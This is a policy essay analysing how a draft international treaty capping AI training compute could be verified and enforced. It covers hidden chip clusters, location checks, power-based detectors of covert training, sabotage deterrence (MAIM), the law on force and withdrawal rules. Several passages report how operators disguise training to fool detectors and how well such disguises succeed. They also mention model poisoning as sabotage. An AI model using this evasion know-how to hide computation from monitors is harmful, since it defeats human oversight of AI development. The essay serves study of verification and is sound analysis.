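How many hidden chips matter depends on how fast they work. Suppose a cheater runs each H100 at half its top speed in an 8-bit format, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A more ordinary 16-bit training run might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴, but inspectors should plan for a skilled opponent. The time a run takes, in seconds, is then

number of operations / (number of chips × 10¹⁵).

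The table applies this to the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and to a repeat of Grok 4's training run, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's description of such sites.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | nothing unusual |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | a shipping container with air conditioning |
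| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | a building with coolers like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | a small building with very large coolers |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | a huge site with its own power lines |

Anyone may keep up to 16 chips undeclared, and 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which supervision begins. A thousand hidden chips would reach the cap in 12 days, so they could finish seven forbidden runs between two updates of the register. Even 130 chips, which would cost roughly $4 million, could finish one within 90 days.

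The draft's limit for modifying existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is even harder to enforce. Sixteen undeclared chips could exceed it in about ten weeks, so compliance depends largely on their owners' honesty.

Stopping somebody from repeating Grok 4's training run would be much easier, since 10,000 hidden chips would need 19 months to complete it. But with methods improving threefold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about two months.

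Satellites are good at finding sites with ten thousand H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The cooling towers or large chillers they need are conspicuous on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Electricity records are also poor at identifying small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred chips.

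Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public material, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that conceals its site may also be harder to detect than the cheater they assume, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. More efficient chips also make inspection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 25,000 after two years without looking any different. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

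*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large underwater site could in principle escape notice, but that satellites would probably detect its construction or maintenance if someone was watching the few shipyards and cable ships capable of the work. Large training runs also need frequent repairs, which are very hard to do under water. The paper considers underground sites easier to maintain.

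Article X of the draft also helps inspectors by forbidding parties to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow contained similar clauses. If a party camouflaged a building site, the others could object to the camouflage itself without first proving what was underneath.

### Tracking new chips

If the tracking required by Article VI covers every new chip, inspectors have to search a state thoroughly only once, when it joins, and any chips it still hides will slowly wear out. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processors. AI chips have so much high-bandwidth memory that they are easy to tell from phone or laptop chips.

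Compliance becomes difficult to check after the sale, when chips pass through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks on American exports that officials could introduce within about a year, and they think the same checks could later serve an international agreement. They rate paper records as the least effective, because sellers can forge them, and on-site inspections as effective but expensive and intrusive. Live video costs less, but inspectors would have to give the staff unexpected instructions to guard against AI-generated images.

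One original suggestion is to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or other office. If 5% of a customer's chips have gone to China and inspectors ask for 60, the chance that they ask for at least one of the missing chips is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056, so a few more removals should not be much trouble. Nobody uses this check for export controls yet. Under a treaty, owners would send the chips to an office of the technical body.

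A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check can still fail if somebody steals the chip's key or takes over the server, and it cannot locate a chip that is switched off in a crate.

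Somebody has already built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These are trivial sums for Nvidia. But Nvidia's version relies on servers that Nvidia runs, and a treaty would need servers that China also trusted.

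American law may soon encourage such checks. The House of Representatives' foreign affairs committee passed the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald quote wording from the bill that requires location checks on exported chips, but ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not force companies to build in tracking and accepts some of their existing security practices. The Senate has put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, but by 11 November the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Congress was still considering it on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

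### Checking what the chips do

Article VII gives inspectors continuous access to declared sites. They may use cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and functions built into the chips. Operators declare their computing jobs, and the technical body can rerun some of them to check the declarations. If these methods cannot show that a site complies with the limits, its owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This gives owners a strong reason to make their sites easy to inspect.

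*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that, unlike enriched uranium, a forbidden computation leaves no physical traces that inspectors in a data centre could use to tell it from a permitted one. But the two do differ while they are running. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference responds to users' requests, which arrive irregularly, and has no step in which the chips update the model's parameters.

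In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could fool detectors based on such differences. Four studies have since tried to test this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the activity counters that chips already contain. This is cheap, but the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could forge the readings.

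In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful cheater would need more chips or more time.

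Both studies built their detectors from examples of AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that uses recordings of permitted work only and flags anything that looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor may later miss such training.

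A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for the whole building that takes at least two readings a second. The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of disguised runs within a day. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

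| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | counters inside the chip | nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | probe on the power cables | one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | probe on the power cables | one H200 | at least 99.9% caught | at least 99.9% caught |
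| Kimpson and colleagues | meter for the whole site | simulated data | at least 96% caught | at least 87% caught within a day |

These results are encouraging, but each probe study used only one chip, and the site meter has been tested only in simulation. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

False alarms could also be a problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to act only on patterns across many chips. The site meter had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% over a day. At 300 sites, that would mean about one false alarm every three days, which inspectors could handle.

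Detecting that training has taken place is easier than measuring how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone set only a loose upper limit on hidden computation, but that re-running the declared work tightens the limit considerably. Inspectors could choose the jobs to re-run at random. If 1% of a site's declared jobs are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors need to be this thorough because 1% of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the draft's cap in 12 days.

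To re-run a job, inspectors need a reliable record of what went into the data centre and what came out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking digital fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. If an operator later gave inspectors different data, the mismatch would reveal it, but the method covers only known sites.

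*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six layers of checks, because any one of them can fail. Some are built into the chips, some sit outside them and some rely on people. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of violations would together catch about 94%, which is more than the 91% needed to deter a state tempted by a tenfold gain. But if any trick that defeated one of the checks also defeated a second, those two would work as a single check, and the three together would catch only 84%.

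### Building the rules into the chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would use the chips themselves to carry out some of the checks that inspectors would otherwise make. Belfield describes chips that cannot form large clusters, and a lock that several parties must all open before a large training run can start, so each has a veto.

Such features are less ready than location checks. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government would take another two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be available within months. They think adding devices to existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

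A mechanism also has to be more widely trusted under a treaty than under export controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the United States can enforce its own export rules with a device that other countries do not trust, and they expect export licences to be among the first uses. Under a treaty, China would have to believe that an American-designed lock had no secret key, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. An external meter is easier to agree on because inspectors can bring several identical ones and let the host choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

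### Why training is getting harder to recognise

Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Article VII therefore lets the technical body limit those connections, so that chips can answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together. Inspectors could check this fairly simply by looking at the cables.

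The difference between training a model and running it for customers is shrinking. Developers now teach a model to reason by having it write many attempts at a problem, scoring them, and adjusting its parameters to favour the better ones. The chips spend most of that time generating text, just as they do for customers. Engineers are also finding ways to train with less communication between distant sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that detectors become less accurate when developers spread a run over several providers. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model leave shorter traces in the power supply.

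A power meter also cannot show whether a model is helping to design its successor or being used for something else. If the parties let sites run only approved models, a remedy Barnett discusses, inspectors could re-run samples of the output to confirm that nobody had substituted a better model.

### Trade secrets and military sites

AI companies would worry that foreign inspectors might steal their models, training methods or customers' data. A meter outside the chip reveals much less than an inspector could learn by reading the code, but it could still leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct models and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well when they cut the number of measurements 256-fold. A treaty could therefore limit how often sensors take measurements, at a rate high enough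 to detect training but too low to reveal much else.

Re-running jobs is harder to reconcile with secrecy because it requires the company's actual code and data. The jobs could be re-run on a sealed machine inside the company's building, whose output would show inspectors only whether the result matched the declaration. Engineers from both countries would have to design that machine together, and the company would need assurance that no other information could leave it. Until such a machine exists, companies would have to show some of their code to inspectors or accept limits on what their chips can do.

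Armed forces and intelligence agencies will object more strongly. Article VII allows sensitive sites to have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may think this unfair. The arrangement could also leave checks weakest where a government would most want to cheat. Exempting military chips altogether would be worse. A thousand exempt H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in less than two weeks, so any exemption large enough to be useful would defeat it.

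A better compromise would combine a meter on the site's power supply with slow connections between its chips, and allow inspectors inside only when the readings look wrong. The host would reveal roughly how much computing it does and when, but not what the computing is for. Some governments would still refuse. The treaty would require chips to stay switched off at any site that these governments won't let anyone check, and a military that depends on those chips may prefer no treaty.

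### Watching research and listening to insiders

Article IX requires each party to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in fields close to the forbidden ones, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would carry out the interviews, job tracking and audits already described. None of this needs new technology, but there is little evidence that it would work. The closest precedent is a centre that Western governments and Russia set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. It kept in contact with the scientists by paying them, which is easier than getting them to report to a foreign inspector.

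Critics can fairly call these interviews surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's own government attend to prevent abuse. That protects people from foreign interrogators, but few would accuse their government of cheating with one of its officials in the room. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private, but many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. A treaty could reduce the intrusion by limiting interviews to people who have recently worked on frontier models, banning unrelated questions, and letting the researcher choose an independent lawyer as the witness.

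Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites and meters miss, such as the purpose of a building or a false entry in a register. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, but with 20 it is only 18%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues influence one another, but a large project is still more likely than a small one to be exposed by its own staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists human sources among the methods that governments could use within a year.

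Informants take serious risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Article X of the MIRI draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that would silence them, and has the parties offer them asylum. These protections go beyond anything in the nuclear treaties. But a government already hiding a forbidden project will hardly hesitate to arrest the person who exposed it, so asylum is the most important of these protections.

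The draft also contradicts itself on this point. One paragraph requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, and another requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Taken literally, the second requirement would send a Chinese engineer's report of a hidden data centre to Beijing, along with any identifying details. In the final text, the duty to share should exclude names and anything else that could identify the source.

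Rewards might persuade more people to report violations. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but it still needs House approval. It would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a fine as large as the $252 million Applied Materials paid, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see rewards under a treaty as paying their citizens to betray them. Governments might object less if the rewards were only for reports about companies and came from the companies' fines.

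## Responding to a violation

When a satellite image, a missing serial number or a whistleblower points to a forbidden project, the other parties have to decide how to respond. Most treaties set out a series of steps that starts with a request for an explanation and ends with coercion. The later steps are harsher, but they require better evidence, wider agreement among governments or a willingness to risk war.

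### From a question to coercion

The table shows how the steps would work under the MIRI draft, whose council consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus.

| Step | Who decides | How soon it works | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | any party | answer due within five days | any party |
| Challenge inspection | the council | access within 24 hours of the decision | any party except a council member that objects |
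| Finding of a violation | the council | no deadline | any party except a council member that objects |
| Loss of rights, such as permission to train | the council | days, at declared sites | any party except a council member that objects |
| Halt to chip supply | the technical body, subject to a veto | years | states that cannot make their own chips |
| Sanctions | each government | months to years | mainly states without powerful friends |
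| Disabling of hardware | the council, or whoever holds a key to the chips | minutes if the chips have a lock, otherwise when the host gives in | mainly owners of locked chips |
| Sabotage or military force | any party | hours to weeks | in practice, weaker states |

The penalties in the middle of the table are slow compared with the breakout time. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted temporary limits almost seven years later. Syria lost its vote in the chemical weapons organisation four years after the attacks that led to the penalty. A state cut off from new chips would still have 98% of its old ones after a year. Such penalties cannot stop a training run that takes two months, though they can deter a government that worries about its economy several years ahead.

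Only disabling the chips or using force could stop such a run in time. A council order to give up hardware works only if the state obeys or outsiders control a lock on the chips.

### An imagined breach

Suppose Ruritania, an invented country, is a party to the treaty but has no seat on the council. It has hidden 10,000 H100s in a disused factory and starts a training run there on the day Japan notices very large coolers on the roof.

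Japan notifies Ruritania of its concern under Article XI and informs the director-general and the council. Ruritania has 36 hours to acknowledge the message. By the earlier calculation, the run passes the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after 28 hours, so Ruritania could break the limit before its acknowledgement is due.

Ruritania has five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Ruritania says the building is a cold store for fish. Article XI does not require it to stop the disputed work or preserve its records in the meantime. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site only after the council has called for an inspection, so Ruritania has at least five days to move chips or delete files.

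Japan then asks the council for a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council to decide, but suppose it agrees after three days. Ruritania must open the site by day nine. Inspectors find the chips, and on day twelve the council rules that Ruritania has violated the treaty. By then the run has used about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap but only 2% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

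The procedure is fast enough for now, since Ruritania would need 19 months to repeat Grok 4's training run with those chips. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after four years Ruritania could use the same chips to train an equally capable model in about a week, before any inspector entered the building.

If Ruritania refuses to let anyone in, the council can treat the refusal as a violation, order Ruritania to surrender its chips, call for sanctions and recommend Protective Actions under Article XII. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of the chips and military strikes on the data centre. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first unless time is short.

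Article XII also limits what the attacker may do. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government. It must stop once the technical body or another coalition body certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once Ruritania verifiably gives up the chips. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards.

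Governments with 19 months left to respond could try sanctions and a blockade before bombing, but if they had only a week, every case would count as an emergency and they could skip the milder steps. Faster progress in AI research would therefore make the treaty more dangerous to enforce as well as harder to verify.

Article XII also covers small breaches. Because Article II presumes that any unauthorised project above the limits aims at superintelligence, a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could formally qualify for a Protective Action. Only the proportionality requirement would protect its data centre. A final text should allow force only against projects far above the cap, or projects in which inspectors have found dangerous abilities.

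### When the violator sits on the council

If the hidden factory were in the United States or China, the accused government would still have to answer the question, but it could then block the inspection, the finding and every penalty in Article XI. Only the other power could then respond, by acting under Article XII, which requires "credible evidence" but no decision by the council.

If China accused the United States of a violation, Chinese inspectors could stop approving supervised American training runs, but this would matter little if the US government were secretly building a much larger system. China could also restrict exports of rare earths. If the United States accused China, it could ask its allies to stop servicing Chinese chip factories. Both the export restrictions and the servicing halt would take months to do serious damage.

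The strongest peaceful response would be for the other parties to stop observing the limits too. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers often give disarmament as the example, since a state that keeps its promise when others don't puts itself in danger. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

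The threat to resume work is credible because a government that thinks its rival is cheating will want to resume anyway. However, carrying out the threat restarts the race. When Russia refused nuclear inspections in 2023, the United States withheld its own data in return, and Russia did not change course. An AI treaty could list smaller reciprocal steps that the accuser could take without ending the treaty, such as suspending the same inspection right that its rival denied or raising its own limit by the amount that its rival went over.

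Article XII also lets China attack the site in Nevada if the evidence is credible and the attack is measured, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine an American president keeping that promise, and Chinese generals would be reckless to rely on it. The council's review would not restrain either power. For example, the council could not find that China had attacked without good reason unless China agreed.

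### The law on force

The UN Charter has prohibited states from using or threatening force against each other since 1945. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft cites Article 51 and adds that AI threats develop so fast that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions", a claim many lawyers would reject.

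Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the US government claimed a wider right to act against threats even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain.

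A training run hardly fits Webster's test. It may take months, and the government behind it may have no plan to attack anyone. If the danger is that engineers lose control of the system, there is no attacker in the usual sense.

The best legal argument for acting early is that there may be no later chance. Britain's attorney general said in 2017 that whether an attack is imminent depends partly on whether the victim will have another opportunity to defend itself. A state facing a finished superintelligence might not have one. But he was discussing planned armed attacks, mainly by terrorists, and few governments have accepted that a dangerous technology alone justifies self-defence.

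Governments have sometimes condemned early strikes without punishing them. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. When Israel destroyed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, few governments protested.

States that joined the treaty would have accepted Article XII in advance, and consent can make foreign force lawful, for instance when a government invites another country's troops. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent years ahead to an attack that it opposes when it happens. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The drafters' case for using force against non-parties is weaker still, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined.

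A Security Council resolution would settle whether a response to a violation is legal. The Council has wide freedom to decide what threatens the peace, so it could probably treat a forbidden AI project as a threat. A permanent member accused of a breach must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, but it can veto sanctions and the use of force. The Council could therefore authorise force against Ruritania if none of the five permanent members protected it, but it could not authorise force against the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution.

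### Why the draft states the threat openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They prefer to state theirs explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when a government knows what it risks. The threat also has to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. Putting the threat in writing can also set limits on the use of force.

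The draft also makes force easier to use. Article V concentrates chips in declared sites partly because other states can watch and disable them more easily there. This gives governments more reason to fear, as Iran does, that inspections help attackers.

MIRI, the institute behind the draft, has been associated with this idea for some time. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine in 2023 for a moratorium whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

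Other governments may fear that a powerful state will use the clause as a pretext. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone, if necessary, with the "sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order it guaranteed in Cyprus. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, a few days after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and its troops are still in the north of the island. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation more explicitly, but a powerful state could interpret that ban just as freely.

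An attacker may also be wrong about its target. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because it believed the factory was involved in making nerve gas. The main physical evidence was a soil sample, and the United States never proved its case. The factory had produced a large share of Sudan's medicines.

Even quite accurate intelligence will wrongly flag many buildings if violations are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious buildings contain forbidden projects, and that an intelligence service correctly identifies 90% of the buildings with such projects and 95% of those without. It will flag 18 buildings that contain forbidden projects and 49 that don't, so only 27% of the flagged buildings will contain one. Among buildings also flagged by a second, independent check with the same accuracy, the share would be 87%. The numbers are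 invented, but they illustrate why inspections should come before force. A government with nothing to hide would then have a good reason to admit inspectors quickly.

Even a justified strike by one nuclear power on another could start a much larger war. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969. Both held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons in the first case and only a few in the second. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre today would be far more dangerous. The country attacked might not know whether more attacks were coming, or whether a cyberattack had also reached its military systems.

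Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The bombing also made verification harder. Inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes.

Article XII is easiest to justify using against a small state that has refused an inspection, particularly if the Security Council agrees. In a dispute between the United States and China, it adds little to what each could do anyway, and its promise of no retaliation could do harm if either country believed it.

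### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They expect powerful states to disrupt any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, because a state that had it alone could dominate the others or lose control of it. If every government knows this, the threat should deter them all from attempting such a project.

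The name MAIM comes from "mutual assured destruction", the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states would instead act before the dangerous project succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. The paper points out that large data centres are hard to put underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that states could block the supply of chips for months or years.

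*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff may arise by default. The steps it describes escalate from cyberattacks and "model poisoning", which secretly corrupts an AI model, to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It mentions the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, a case that also shows how long sabotage can take. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment for making heavy water at the Vemork plant in February 1943, but production resumed within months. The Allies then bombed the plant and, in February 1944, sank a ferry carrying its remaining heavy water.

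Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue, since the sabotage might fail. In the earlier inequality, the extra loss from being caught is close to zero, so sabotage would have to succeed almost every time to deter a state.

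Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. These effects could slow the rival down, but they fall well short of preventing superintelligence.

The critics also question whether a government would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. However, AI systems already lead some of this research under human supervision, and an outsider would struggle to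 tell when that supervision had become a formality.

The time available to respond is also disputed. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, in most projections it takes months to years. They add that states could choose an earlier red line, and that some ambiguity can help. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has destroyed the grid.

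Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would have reason to fear for its position as a great power if American AI were far ahead, but little reason if its own systems stayed nearly as good. A treaty that kept both countries at similar levels would therefore weaken the motive for sabotage.

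Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would be the right one to attack. He also thinks that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This second objection applies fully if a great power openly abandons the treaty and uses all its data centres, but it is weaker if the target is one hidden site in a country that has otherwise kept the treaty.

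Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also hide, disperse and defend their data centres so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

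Resilience of this kind conflicts with the MIRI draft, which puts chips in a few declared places and forbids parties from concealing them. It could also lead states to threaten cruder attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only deterrent left. Protecting data centres would make both sides safer only if Mazarr's promise not to attack held.

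A treaty would remove some of MAIM's weaknesses. A compute threshold is a clearer red line than "recursion", and inspectors can correct false suspicions before anyone acts on them. In return, mutual threats could provide some of the pressure that the council cannot apply to its own members. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to verification and enforceable agreements. But a government that fears sabotage may hide its chips, and inspectors would then have to find them before a treaty could work.

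### Leaving the treaty

A state that wants to resume forbidden work can also openly withdraw from the treaty. Most arms control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" have endangered the state's supreme interests. The state usually has to give its reasons, but it doesn't need a court or council to accept them.

| Treaty | Notice required | States that have left |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though its status is disputed |
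| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | none |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States (2002) |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | United States (2019) |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | none |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | – |

A long notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or prepare, but it helps only if inspectors stay in place and the chips remain under control. Otherwise, a state with 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run six times in twelve months.

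Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a departing state must spend the year before it leaves proving it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. The council must approve any custodian for the chips and equipment the state gives up. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for withdrawal requirements this strict. They think these requirements would reduce the need for Protective Actions, which Article XV expressly allows against former parties.

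In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to sell nuclear goods only if the buyer agreed that the supplier could demand them back if the buyer ended or broke its safeguards agreement. Chip sellers could put a similar clause in their contracts. They could also lease chips to foreign customers under leases that would end if the customer's state left the treaty. Seizing chips that a government refused to return would still require force, but the owner could immediately stop repairs and software updates.

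The switches that parties could put in each other's clusters would work much faster, but they would shut the chips off permanently. Someone could use them in a trade dispute or an unrelated war, or hackers could gain control of them. A lock that pauses chips until both governments renew a licence would be safer, because the governments could undo a mistake.

Article XV works worst when a council member leaves. The departing member keeps its veto during the notice period, so it can reject every custodian proposed for its own chips. If the United States left before the council had grown, China would be the only remaining member. The treaty should suspend a departing member's vote on its own case and name the custodian in advance.

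The timing of the chip surrender also needs to change, because a state that has decided to race has little reason to give up its chips in the twelfth month of its notice period. Article XV could instead require the state to switch off its large clusters, with inspectors watching, on the day it gives notice of withdrawal, and let it switch them on again if it decides to stay. If it refused, the other parties would learn its intentions almost a year earlier. But strict exit rules also discourage states from joining, because a government that doubts the treaty will last may not want to risk its whole AI industry on it.
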